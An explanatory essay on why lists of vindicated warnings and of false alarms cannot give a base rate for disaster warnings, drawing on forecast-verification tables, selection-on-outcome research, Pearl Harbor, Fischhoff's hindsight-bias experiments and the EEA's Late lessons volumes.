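# Counting the warnings that came true: selection bias in historical base rates for predicted disasters

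## Why a list of correct warnings gives no base rate

People often judge a new warning of disaster by the record of earlier warnings, which they usually see as a list. Two such lists are familiar. One contains warnings that governments and firms ignored and that proved right. Its standard entries are tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol, which the public-health blog The Pump Handle put first when it described the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a large collection of such cases. Asbestos has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that people get by inhaling the fibres, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

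The other list holds warnings that did not come true, including warnings about coffee and trains. *Demonized inventions* (Onusseit, 2023) recounts that in the early years of the railway some people feared an illness known in Germany as "railway sickness", which they blamed on vibration and speeds of up to 30 kilometres per hour. The list also includes the biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction, in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, that hundreds of millions of people would starve within a decade. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) points out that the mass starvation never came.

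Both lists are supposed to help show how often warnings come true. Readers will probably answer "often" after reading about asbestos and "hardly ever" after reading about railway sickness. The lists support neither answer, because the frequency is the number of warnings that came true divided by the total number of warnings, and neither list gives that total.

A *warning* here is a public claim, made beforehand, that a named activity or event will or may cause serious harm. It is a *vindicated warning* if people later agree that the predicted harm was real, and a *false alarm* if they later agree that it was not. A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The *base rate* is the share of that class that had the outcome, which here is the share of warnings that came true. Its denominator is the number of all warnings in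 the class, including forgotten ones. Nobody knows that number for warnings in general, and this is the *denominator problem*.

A base rate also depends on the reference class. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but also gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. If doctors test 1,000 people at random, about eleven test positive and ten of them are healthy, so a positive result means only about a 9% chance of disease. Among people who come to a clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever, the disease is far more common, so a positive result is much more likely to be correct. The share of warnings that come true may well depend on the kind of warning too. Toxicologists' warnings about solvents need not come true as often as forecasts of famine.

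People also don't always agree on what happened. Coffee is a stock example of a false alarm, but Scott Alexander notes on the blog Astral Codex Ten that monarchs feared coffee houses would breed revolution, and that organizing in coffee houses did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. Whether coffee counts as a false alarm depends on which harm we think the warning was about. Academic arguments about case selection also sometimes get stuck on disagreement over the outcome being studied, according to *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research.

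### Warned or not, harmed or not

Suppose that people do agree on the outcomes. Every case then falls into one of four cells.

| | Harm occurred | No harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning given** | A: vindicated warnings | B: false alarms |
| **No warning given** | C: disasters without a warning | D: harmless cases without a warning |

The table is standard in weather forecasting, where arguments over how to score tornado predictions go back to at least 1884 (Glahn 2005). CAWCR, an Australian weather-research centre, illustrates it with an invented year of rain forecasts. Forecasters predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 and stayed dry on 38. They predicted no rain on the other 245 days, and it rained on 23 and stayed dry on 222.

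The top row gives the share of warnings that came true, A/(A + B). For the rain forecasts, this is 82 out of 120, or 68%. The left-hand column gives the share of disasters that were preceded by a warning, A/(A + C), which is 82 out of 105, or 78%, for the same forecasts.

For rain the two figures are close, but they can differ greatly. Suppose a field had 20 disasters, each preceded by one warning, and another 180 warnings that came to nothing. An investigator who studies only the disasters will find that every one was preceded by a warning. But someone who hears a new warning from the same field, and knows nothing else about it, should expect it to have a one in ten chance of coming true.

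A list of vindicated warnings contains only cases from cell A, where a warning was followed by the predicted disaster. It shows that warnings sometimes precede disasters, but not how often, because calculating that share also requires the disasters in cell C, which no one warned about. It also can't show how often warnings come true, because it omits the failed warnings in cell B. Published lists of failed predictions can't show this either, because they omit cell A.

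The European Environment Agency calls most of its cases "false negatives", meaning that early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. In the table above, those same cases are hits, because the warnings were right. The agency classifies cases by whether governments acted. Its 2013 volume opens with a tally of alleged false alarms in regulation, which also concerns what governments did. Counting needless regulations is different from counting mistaken warnings, because many warnings, right and wrong, never led to a regulation.

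### Two error rates with nearly the same name

The claim that warnings are "usually wrong" could refer to either of two figures. The *false-alarm ratio* is false alarms divided by all warnings issued, B/(A + B). The *false-positive rate* is false alarms divided by all harmless cases, B/(B + D). In the CAWCR example, the same forecasters in the same year had a false-alarm ratio of 38/120, or 32%, and a false-positive rate of 38/260, or 15%.

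The false-alarm ratio and the false-positive rate can differ enormously when events are rare. In 2017 police in Cardiff ran face-recognition software on about 170,000 football fans, and Scientific American reports that the system flagged 2,470 people, 2,297 of them wrongly. Its false-alarm ratio, the share of flags that were wrong, was 93%. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent people it flagged, was only about 1.4%, because nearly everyone in the crowd was innocent and the software flagged few of them. Critics and defenders of such a system can therefore seem to contradict each other while both quoting correct numbers.

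Specialists also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper about American tornado warnings, used "false alarm rate" for the share of warnings that no tornado followed, which is the false alarm ratio. The paper's 2009 correction is titled *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*

The false-positive rate for disaster warnings cannot be calculated, because nobody can count cell D, the cases with neither a warning nor a disaster. Even tornado forecasters can't count it. A forecaster who issues no warning is in effect predicting "no tornado", but Glahn asks how often that happens. It could be counted once an hour, or every ten minutes while a storm is overhead. Analysts have tried several conventions, and the size of D depends on which they pick. For disasters in general, cell D would have to include every product, project and event that worried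 nobody and hurt nobody.

The false-alarm ratio can be calculated from the top row of the table alone, without D. Subtracting it from one gives the base rate of true warnings. To find this rate, a researcher only has to collect the warnings from one field and period and find out how each ended. The hard part is counting the warnings in cell B, because a warning that came to nothing leaves few traces.

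Warnings can be useful even with a high false-alarm ratio. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a missed event are serious enough that forecasters may be right to predict fog too often. The *precautionary principle* applies similar reasoning to public policy, under which authorities should act against a suspected serious harm before scientists have settled whether it is real. The European Environment Agency says they should avoid "paralysis by analysis" and act when there are "reasonable grounds for concern". A government that follows the principle accepts some needless restrictions in exchange for fewer late ones, so supporters and critics of the principle both have reason to want to know the size of cell B.

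### What selective memory does to a list

People compile most lists of warnings from memory or from what books and newspapers still mention. True and false warnings are not equally likely to be remembered or repeated, so the share of true warnings on such a list can differ from the share among all the warnings that were made.

Let T be the number of warnings that came true and F the number that did not. Let *t* be the chance that people remember a true warning and *f* the chance that they remember a false one. On average the list will then hold T × *t* true warnings and F × *f* false ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a reader of the list sees:

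odds in the list = (T × *t*) / (F × *f*) = (T / F) × (*t* / *f*)

The odds in the list equal the true odds times the ratio of the two chances of being remembered.

In the invented field above, 20 of 200 warnings came true, so the actual odds are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. If people remember 90% of the true warnings and 5% of the false ones, the ratio of those two rates is 18, and the remembered odds are 2 to 1. If people instead enjoy stories of foolish prophets, and remember only 5% of the true warnings but 30% of the false ones, the ratio is one sixth and the remembered odds are 1 to 54.

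| | True | False | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 warnings | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| List that keeps 90% of true and 5% of false | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| List that keeps 5% of true and 30% of false | 1 | 54 | about 2% |

Two honest people could therefore look at the same history and conclude, one that warnings mostly come true, the other that they almost never do. More examples would not help either of them. If the field had produced ten times as many warnings and people had remembered them in the same way, the lists would be ten times as long, but the rates would still be 67% and 2%.

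The formula also works in reverse. If a list has 18 true warnings and 9 false ones, a reader who knows that true warnings were 18 times as likely to survive can divide by that ratio and recover the 10% base rate. Without the ratio, the list is compatible with almost any base rate. The rate is 67% if both sorts of warning were equally memorable, and 92% if false ones were six times as memorable. A reader who knows only that true warnings are more memorable can still treat the share in the list as a rough upper limit, because it is probably too high.

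*Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information* (Madey and Gilovich, 1993) provides some experimental evidence on the direction of this bias. It reports four experiments on how people remember events that fit or contradict an expectation. People remembered the confirming events better when the expectation had no date attached, but their memory was more balanced when they knew in advance when the relevant events were likely to occur. Madey and Gilovich traced this difference to attention in the fourth experiment, where people with an undated expectation spent longer on the confirming events.

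Applied to warnings, the finding suggests that people notice a prediction like "this chemical will turn out to be dangerous" only if it comes true, because there is no particular day on which it fails. Ehrlich gave a deadline, which may be part of the reason so many people remember that he missed it. But this extrapolates from individual recall to public memory. Memory also does not always favour what fits, since participants in experiments on impressions of other people often remember the facts that clash with what they expected. The people who compile lists also have their own purposes, and hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it, can turn a vague old remark into a "warning". Nobody has measured *t* and *f* for any of the well-known lists.

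### Choosing cases by how they ended

Political scientists analyzed a closely related problem around 1990. They call it *selection on the dependent variable* (more plainly, *selection on the outcome*). It means choosing cases because of how they turned out, then drawing conclusions about how cases usually turn out or why.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how choosing cases by their outcome can affect a conclusion. Its example is the theory, then held by many scholars, that poor countries grow faster when their governments keep labour under control. The evidence came from countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast and had repressed or co-opted their unions. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or wholly under state control),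 and compared the scores with economic growth per head from 1960 to 1982.

Among East Asian countries, differences in labour repression accounted for 56% of the differences in growth, which seemed to support the theory. Across the developing world as a whole, the figure fell to 7% and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, but nobody had looked at them. The East Asian comparison was misleading even though the countries had been chosen by region rather than growth rate. East Asian economies grew at an average of 5.2% a year, against 1.0% for African ones, so choosing the region came close to choosing the outcome. Geddes noted that such a simple test could not prove the theory false. But Geddes retested three well-known studies and reports that the conclusion of each changed once the cases were chosen without regard to how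 they had ended.

The same lesson applies to warnings. In its chapters on health hazards, the European Environment Agency identifies slow and sometimes obstructive businesses as a common theme. This doesn't show that a warning is probably right when an industry fights it. To find out, one would have to check how industries behaved when the warning was wrong, since a firm with a harmless product also has good reason to fight.

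King, Keohane and Verba (1994) give the rule in *Determining What to Observe* that a choice of cases should leave room for the outcome to vary. Studies of wars alone cannot explain why wars break out. One of their examples closely resembles the problem of warnings. Scholars used to study acute crises to learn how well military threats deter an enemy, but a crisis becomes acute only when deterrence has already failed at some earlier stage. The data left out the cases where deterrence worked early, so a success rate calculated from those crises would be too low. *Averted harm*, meaning harm that did not occur because people heeded a warning, creates the same gap. If a regulator heeds a warning early and the harm never appears, the warning goes unrecorded or, worse, someone records it as a false alarm.

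Selecting on the outcome can be a sound method, and King and Zeng (2001) recommend it for rare events in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. Their data had 303,814 observations, one for each pair of countries in each year, and only 1,042 were of pairs at war. A researcher can keep all the wars, take a small random sample of the peaceful observations, and learn what makes war more likely with very little loss of accuracy. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design.

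The asbestos list and the coffee list do not together form a case-control study. Each group in such a study has to be complete or randomly drawn, and these lists are neither. The two groups must also come from comparable populations. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver-cancer patients from one hospital with healthy people from the whole country, because the patients also differ in having sought care and received the right tests. Similarly, an environmental agency's files on industrial chemicals and a collection of old jokes about trains differ in much more than whether the warnings were right. Even a perfect case-control study would not yield a base rate. Researchers who use the method to study wars have to get the overall share of wars from another source, and the same would be true of the overall share of correct warnings.

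People in debates rarely attempt even this much. Astral Codex Ten discusses the habit of answering worries about AI with a single old warning about coffee, and compares it to arguing that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. A hundred things may matter as much as tanks. If the speaker searched for points in Russia's favour, the tanks show only that Russia leads on at least one of the hundred, which everybody would have guessed. If the speaker came upon the tanks without looking for anything in particular, they are weak evidence, like one ball drawn from an urn. Likewise, the value of a single old warning as evidence depends on how the speaker chose it, which speakers seldom mention.

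Sometimes the passage of time determines which cases are left to study. *Survivorship bias* is the error of treating the cases that got through some filter as if they were all the cases. King, Keohane and Verba mention European scholars who underrated early African art because much of it was in wood, which rots, while other cultures had carved in stone. They also cite the historian Charles Tilly on Europe, which had some five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. A history of France, Spain and England therefore covers states that were unusual in surviving.

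Old warnings pass through such a filter when a compiler starts from things that are still around. Feifer (2018) spent years with a collaborator reading past alarms about dozens of "innovations now taken for granted" and concluded that the effect of an innovation is "almost never as bad as predicted". People take an innovation for granted only if it has stayed in use, and a product that did as much damage as its critics feared has often left the market. A collection like this would leave out leaded petrol, however many people had warned against it.

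## Pearl Harbor and the experiments on hindsight

Even a compiler who found every warning ever made in a field would know how each one turned out, and that knowledge can change how good a warning seems to have been. The classic study of this problem is Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which examines the Japanese air attack of 7 December 1941 on the American fleet in Hawaii. The American government was reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages at the time, but the attack still surprised it.

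The historian Roberta Wohlstetter divided the information that reached American officials into *signals*, which were clues to what Japan was going to do, and *noise*, the mass of irrelevant or misleading clues around them. *Surprise at Pearl Harbor* (Slackman, 1981), a National Park Service study that draws on her book, describes many examples of both.

The signals began as early as January 1941, when Peru's minister in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. The American ambassador reported it to Washington. In March the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii, General Martin and Admiral Bellinger, wrote that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu would be an air attack, probably launched from carriers within 300 miles. Later that year Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu for the positions of ships in the harbour. In November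 Japan told its diplomats to destroy their code books, and on the 27th the Navy Department sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, a dispatch to be considered a "war warning".

The same officials had plenty of reasons to look elsewhere. Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, later recalled about fifty reports that Japan was preparing to invade Russia. In November observers saw large convoys of Japanese troops heading for Southeast Asia. On the day of the war warning, the heads of the Army and Navy sent President Roosevelt a list of places that Japan might attack. They named the Burma Road, Thailand, Malaya, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and Russia's Pacific coast, but not Hawaii, which the war warning also left out.

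Nobody in American intelligence knew where the Japanese carriers were, either. Analysts tracked ships by their radio call signs, but Japan changed these on 1 November and again on 1 December, and its shore stations broadcast false traffic. While the strike force was sailing towards Hawaii in radio silence, analysts at Pearl Harbor placed a carrier division in the Japanese-held Marshall Islands. The National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018) quotes a differing report of 27 November from another naval intelligence unit, which could not confirm any carriers in Japan's island territories because the best sources put them elsewhere.

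Much of the noise was accurate, since Japan later invaded Thailand, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. Reports about those places count as noise only to someone asking about Pearl Harbor, and few people had a reason to single it out until Japan bombed it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter on this point in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975): "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Before the event, she wrote, the same signal is obscure and has conflicting meanings.

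The requests for ship positions show why. Tokyo exchanged similar messages with its consulates in the Canal Zone, San Diego, Seattle and the Philippines, so an American analyst would have expected a query about Pearl Harbor whether or not Japan meant to attack it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of such a query was 90% if Japan was planning an attack and 80% if it was only gathering intelligence. An analyst who had put the chance of an attack at 5% should then have raised it to 5.6%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later paper on Pearl Harbor, uses this kind of model, in which each signal changes the probabilities of several scenarios and the analyst has to decide whether to raise the alarm or wait to learn more. Once the attack on 7 December had ruled out the other scenarios, the query seemed to have only one possible meaning.

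According to *Roberta Wohlstetter*, History News Network's summary of Wohlstetter's argument, earlier alarms had also lowered America's guard, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Some of the most striking evidence was not readable in 1941. The Naval History and Heritage Command describes a collection of Japanese naval messages, including one sent to the strike force on 27 November, that codebreakers worked through only later, while Congress was investigating the attack. Anyone who finds these messages in an archive today can easily mistake them for a warning that somebody ignored.

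### Whether the warnings were good enough to act on

Some writers think this account excuses the commanders too easily. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that they had ample warning and kept waiting for certainty. American war games had opened with a Japanese carrier attack on Pearl Harbor. In December 1940 Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded naval forces in Hawaii, warned that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike there. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft, which the officer on duty took for American bombers arriving from the mainland.

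The requests for ship positions are the most specific item. Tokyo had divided the harbour into lettered areas, and on 18 November Togo (1941), the Japanese foreign minister, asked Honolulu which ships were anchored in and near Pearl Harbor. American translators finished translating that message on 5 December, two days before the attack. Kimmel later said that the requests would have alerted him if he had known of them.

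Slackman gives the main replies. American intelligence officers gave little weight to the ship queries because similar ones concerned other ports, and because American plans called for the fleet to leave Pearl Harbor as soon as war broke out. The rumour from Peru's minister arrived within weeks of the first written proposal for the raid, and Japan made its final decision only in the autumn. Washington was correct when it told Kimmel in early 1941 that no such attack seemed imminent. Martin and Bellinger had described what an attack on Oahu would look like, but had not predicted that one would come.

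These replies explain why nobody named the target but do less to excuse the lack of precautions. By the end of November both commanders in Hawaii knew that war might start within days. Kimmel did not tell Bellinger, who was responsible for long-range air patrols, and the patrols did not increase. His Army counterpart, General Walter Short, prepared for sabotage and reported this to Washington, but nobody there corrected him. Copple concludes that military plans should not depend on an unambiguous warning. Wohlstetter would have agreed on this point, since she concluded that planners must "accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it".

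It is also unclear how much a better warning would have helped. Unlike those in Hawaii, American forces in the Philippines had a machine for decoding Japan's diplomatic messages. They also had about nine hours' notice after the raid on Pearl Harbor, but Slackman found them no better prepared when the Japanese attacked than the forces in Hawaii had been.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight bias*, a chapter about his early research, Fischhoff recalls that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced his doctoral work. He wanted to test experimentally whether knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable, and whether people notice this effect on their own judgment.

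Students at two Israeli universities each read one of four passages, about 150 words long, with four possible endings. One passage described the war that Britain began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, another described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two came from psychotherapy cases. Fischhoff chose events obscure enough that readers would not know the real ending. He randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group learned no ending, and each of the others read a final sentence that presented one of the four endings as fact. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

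The table gives the average estimates for the Gurkha war, with about twenty readers in each group. The British actually won.

| Ending | Readers who learned no ending | Readers who learned this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

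Each group rated the ending it was given as more likely than uninformed readers did, even when that ending was false. The figures in the right-hand column add up to 171%, although only one of the endings could have happened. Fischhoff ran two of the passages twice, which gave him 24 such comparisons. The reported ending was rated more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Unlikely endings tended to gain the most in relative terms, which matters for disasters because most people think them unlikely beforehand.

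Readers also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who believed the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who were told no ending. This is close to an experimental version of Wohlstetter's claim, because the ending affected which facts looked like signals.

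Learning an outcome can justify a higher estimate of its probability. Someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars, and then hears that they won a fifth, can reasonably think better of their chances. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of uninformed readers. He asked 94 more students to guess how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and the ending they had read raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8. The first comparison is somewhat weaker because he reused the uninformed readers from the earlier experiment.

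Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events they had called very unlikely did take place, but they remembered almost no such surprises.

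### How large the effect is

Later research generally confirms the effect, but its size varies widely. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. The effect depended on how familiar people were with the task and was unusually large for almanac questions, which test general knowledge.

Psychologists often express such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.35. Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) closely replicated Fischhoff's second experiment, using 890 people, and found a larger effect, with a *d* of 0.60. The same researchers also used 608 people to repeat a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on judgments about the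 future. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, a page in a catalogue of replications, gives a *d* of 0.40 for that replication.

Not every replication worked. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failures, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025), though these look like two reports of one project. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their methods and analysis before they began, and repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew an ending and people who did not, and pooling all the comparisons gave an effect size (*d*) of only 0.12.

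Hindsight bias is therefore probably real, but nobody can correct an old judgment by subtracting a standard number of points. All these figures also come from short exercises on events that mattered little to the participants. A historian who has spent years on a disaster may be either more biased or less biased than a student filling in a questionnaire.

The first danger in collecting warnings is that the warner's case will look stronger than it was. A compiler who knows that a product killed people will tend to give more weight to the early evidence against it and less to the evidence that seemed to clear it. Readers may then conclude that only fools could have ignored the warning. They may also think a new warning is weak because its evidence is mixed, even though the old warning's evidence was mixed too.

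### One warning, scored twice

Hindsight also affects which warnings people judge to have come true. General Billy Mitchell of the Army Air Service toured the Pacific in the early 1920s and came home warning publicly that Japan was a threat. His report of several hundred pages, dated 24 October 1924, described how Japan might attack Hawaii. American Heritage's *Billy Mitchell’s Prophecy* (2025) prints that part of the report. Air University's *Billy Mitchell and the Rise of Naval Airpower* gives the forces Japan actually used.

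| Mitchell's plan of 1924 | December 1941 | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| A surprise air attack on Oahu | It happened | Right |
| Attack at 7:30 a.m. | 7:55 a.m. | Nearly right |
| Submarines land 60 fighters on Niihau island, ships land 100 bombers on Midway, and all attack from land | 353 aircraft flew from six carriers | Wrong |
| The aim is to seize the Hawaiian Islands | Japan raided the base and left | Wrong |
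| Seven groups of targets, including airfields, fuel tanks and Honolulu's water supply, but not battleships | Airfields and eight battleships | Partly right |
| Japan seizes Guam during the operation | Japan took Guam within days | Right |

A strict scorer would say that Mitchell foresaw an air raid but was wrong about its purpose and how the aircraft would get there. The strictest would not score the plan, because Mitchell was describing what Japan would do if it decided to take the islands. He also gave no date, and the attack came seventeen years later.

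Popular accounts are more generous to Mitchell. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Brig. Gen. William "Billy" Mitchell* calls him a prophet and compares his predicted attack time of 7:30 with the actual 7:55. It also says he predicted a Sunday morning, but the plan that American Heritage prints gives an hour and no day of the week. *This Army Pilot Proved Airplanes Could Sink Battleships and Predicted Pearl Harbor* (2025) calls his predictions "proven right". These accounts include the details that match but omit the submarines.

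*Book Review* (Kolb, 2017), which reviews a book about Mitchell's prediction, mentions two earlier writers who had imagined a war between Japan and the United States. Homer Lea's 1909 book had maps of Japanese invasions of the Philippines and California, of which only the first happened. In 1921 Hector Bywater described a Pacific naval war. When many people make detailed forecasts about the same region, some of the details will probably match whatever happens, and a compiler who starts from the event will find them. Martin and Bellinger's 1941 estimate fits the raid better than Mitchell's plan does, since it has the aircraft coming from carriers, but Mitchell is better known for predicting the attack.

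Loose scoring has some justification, since the stronger air defences Mitchell wanted on Oahu would also have been useful against carrier aircraft. It becomes a problem when a compiler scores hits loosely and misses strictly, or the reverse. Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation is a false alarm if judged by what he predicted, but it could count as a hit if the test were only that famines would continue. That test is about as lenient as the one that credits Mitchell with predicting the attack.

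### Remedies

The simplest remedy for hindsight bias is to tell people to ignore how things turned out. Follow-up experiments by Fischhoff suggest that this does little, since the bias hardly shrank when the students in them tried it.

Historians prefer to work from documents of the time, which avoids the false memories that Fischhoff and Beyth found, but they still have to interpret those documents. *Critical Period*, a chapter from the Army Pearl Harbor Board's investigation, cites letters of early 1941 in which General Short and his superiors treated air attack as a primary threat. The Board concluded that the responsible authorities "all expected an air attack before Pearl Harbor", although Short and Bloch had both testified that the attack took them completely by surprise. Their testimony may have been self-serving, but a commander can call air attack the main danger in February without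 expecting one in December. It is safer to read everything that reached an official in a given period, including the fifty reports about Russia, before asking what the official should have believed.

Raters who do not know the outcome cannot be biased by it, and Fischhoff's uninformed groups show that such judgments are easy to collect. The method suits obscure cases, such as an old warning about a little-known chemical, much better than Pearl Harbor, because every rater knows how Pearl Harbor ended. The raters also need a summary to read, and its writer may know the outcome. Fischhoff took his Gurkha passage from a history book whose author knew who had won, so even his uninformed readers saw facts that a historian had selected in hindsight. Giving raters the original documents would largely solve this problem, but they would have much more to read.

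Fixed scoring rules deal with vague warnings. The compiler decides in advance what counts as the predicted harm, how severe it must be and how soon it must come, and applies the same test to every case. The deadline alone can change the result. For example, Mitchell's warning of an air attack passes with a limit of twenty years but not ten. A compiler who already knows the history can still choose a limit that gives the answer they want, so it is better for someone else to set the rules before seeing the cases. There is less evidence on how well this works than on hindsight bias itself. It works best for warnings about events still to come, as in the Nixon study, where the researchers had the list of events and the forecasts before the trips began.

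Even with good rules, a scorer cannot mark a single warning that something *may* happen as right or wrong. Fischhoff pointed out that nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%. A scorer can test such estimates only in groups, by checking whether about 7% of the events given a 7% chance occurred.

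## Two collections of ignored warnings that proved right

Mitchell's report is a single case, and people who want to learn from ignored warnings usually turn to a collection of them. Two collections have been especially influential. The European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings* in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013, mainly to explain why governments act late. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both former White House security officials, published *Warnings* in 2017. They also wanted to help readers recognize a true warning in advance, which is much harder to learn from a collection of true warnings.

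### The *Late lessons* volumes

The 2001 volume has 14 case studies. Eight concern pollutants and industrial materials: asbestos, benzene, PCBs, sulphur dioxide, the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, the petrol additive MTBE, the ship paint ingredient TBT and the contamination of the Great Lakes. The others deal with radiation, overfishing, mad cow disease, hormones and antibiotics that make farm animals grow faster, and DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The 2013 volume added 20 more, including leaded petrol, tobacco smoke, the pesticide DDT and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

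The European Environment Agency asked specialists to write the chapters. It gave the 2001 authors four questions: when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did about it and when, what the costs and benefits of their action or inaction were, and what later decision-makers can learn. The 2013 authors had seven questions.

The answers to the first two questions were the most striking. Reports of injuries from radiation date from 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the European Environment Agency's cases together, found that effective action often came decades after someone had identified the problem, and sometimes more than a century after. The question about costs and benefits was the hardest. Most contributors were technical experts rather than economists, and the editors saw no credible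 way to reduce the pros and cons to a single figure. The volume therefore covers the harm that delay caused in much more detail than what earlier action would have cost.

Some of the hazards went a long time without any warning. Nobody suspected before 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the damage DES did to the children of women who took it was a complete surprise. The editors call this *ignorance*. They distinguish it from *risk*, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and from *uncertainty*, where people know the outcomes but not the probabilities.

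Several of the twelve lessons are about gathering evidence, for instance by monitoring health and the environment over long periods and checking how people use a product in practice. Others advise governments to listen to workers and local people, compare a product with its alternatives, and keep regulators independent of the firms they regulate. Mad cow disease shows what the editors wanted to prevent. British scientists identified it in 1986, and the government's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989. Before then, officials reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence, although nobody was trying to collect any. The research eventually found that cows did pass the disease to their calves.

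### How the agency chose its cases

The European Environment Agency chose topics for the 2013 volume on the advice of its editor, who worked with an editorial team, an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The agency did not draw cases from a *sampling frame*, a list compiled without regard to outcomes.

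The agency looked for authors who already knew their subject well, and some had taken part in the events. Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had spent 25 years evaluating and regulating toxic substances for the American government, according to the European Environment Agency's notes on its authors. Two of the three authors on TBT worked for Greenpeace. Jim Bridges, who co-wrote the chapter on growth hormones, had advised the European Union when it defended its ban on them at the World Trade Organization. Other experts reviewed the chapters, but people this close to a subject may be slower than an outsider to conclude that an alarm was needless.

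edie reports that the agency told authors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" instead of with modern hindsight. That was sensible, although Fischhoff's experiments suggest that such instructions have little effect.

The first volume's editors also preferred hazards no longer in serious dispute. *Climate change*, a chapter by Grassl and Metz in the second volume, explains that the 2001 editors left climate change out because it was still too controversial. They feared that arguments about it would distract readers from established cases such as asbestos. Yet the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already concluded in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on the climate.

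This was a reasonable choice for a book of lessons, but it removed the cases most like a new warning, those where experts still disagree. The second volume did include climate change. According to its preface, the European Environment Agency also "ventured into the uncertainties" of genetically modified products, nanotechnology and mobile phones, among others. The harm in those cases was still disputed, so not all 34 case studies are warnings that proved right.

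In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee, who started the project, counts five examples of precautionary action among the 34 cases. Three come from the 2001 volume: France's ban on TBT in 1984, Europe's ban on hormones in cattle feed, and its "belated but still precautionary" ban on some antibiotics used to promote growth. Hansen and Tickner therefore exaggerate slightly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* when they say that the 2001 cases were all "false negatives", or failures to act. But the 2001 volume includes no case that its editors considered a needless precaution.

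Hansen and Tickner report that the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged. edie mentions the end of sewage-sludge dumping in the North Sea and Y2K as possibilities for later study. Y2K was the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year.

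The lack of suitable examples is only weak evidence that needless precautions are rare. A company that has replaced a banned product may have little interest in reopening the argument, and its trade association may no longer employ anyone who remembers it. Harmlessness is also harder to establish than harm. *Late lessons from early warnings: towards precaution and realism in research and policy*, a related paper, points out an asymmetry in the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether one thing causes another. Meeting a criterion strengthens the case for an effect, but failing to meet it does not strengthen the case against one. Many harmless substances may therefore remain under suspicion indefinitely. Editors who accept only well-established cases would then find many vindicated warnings and few false alarms, even if most warnings were false.

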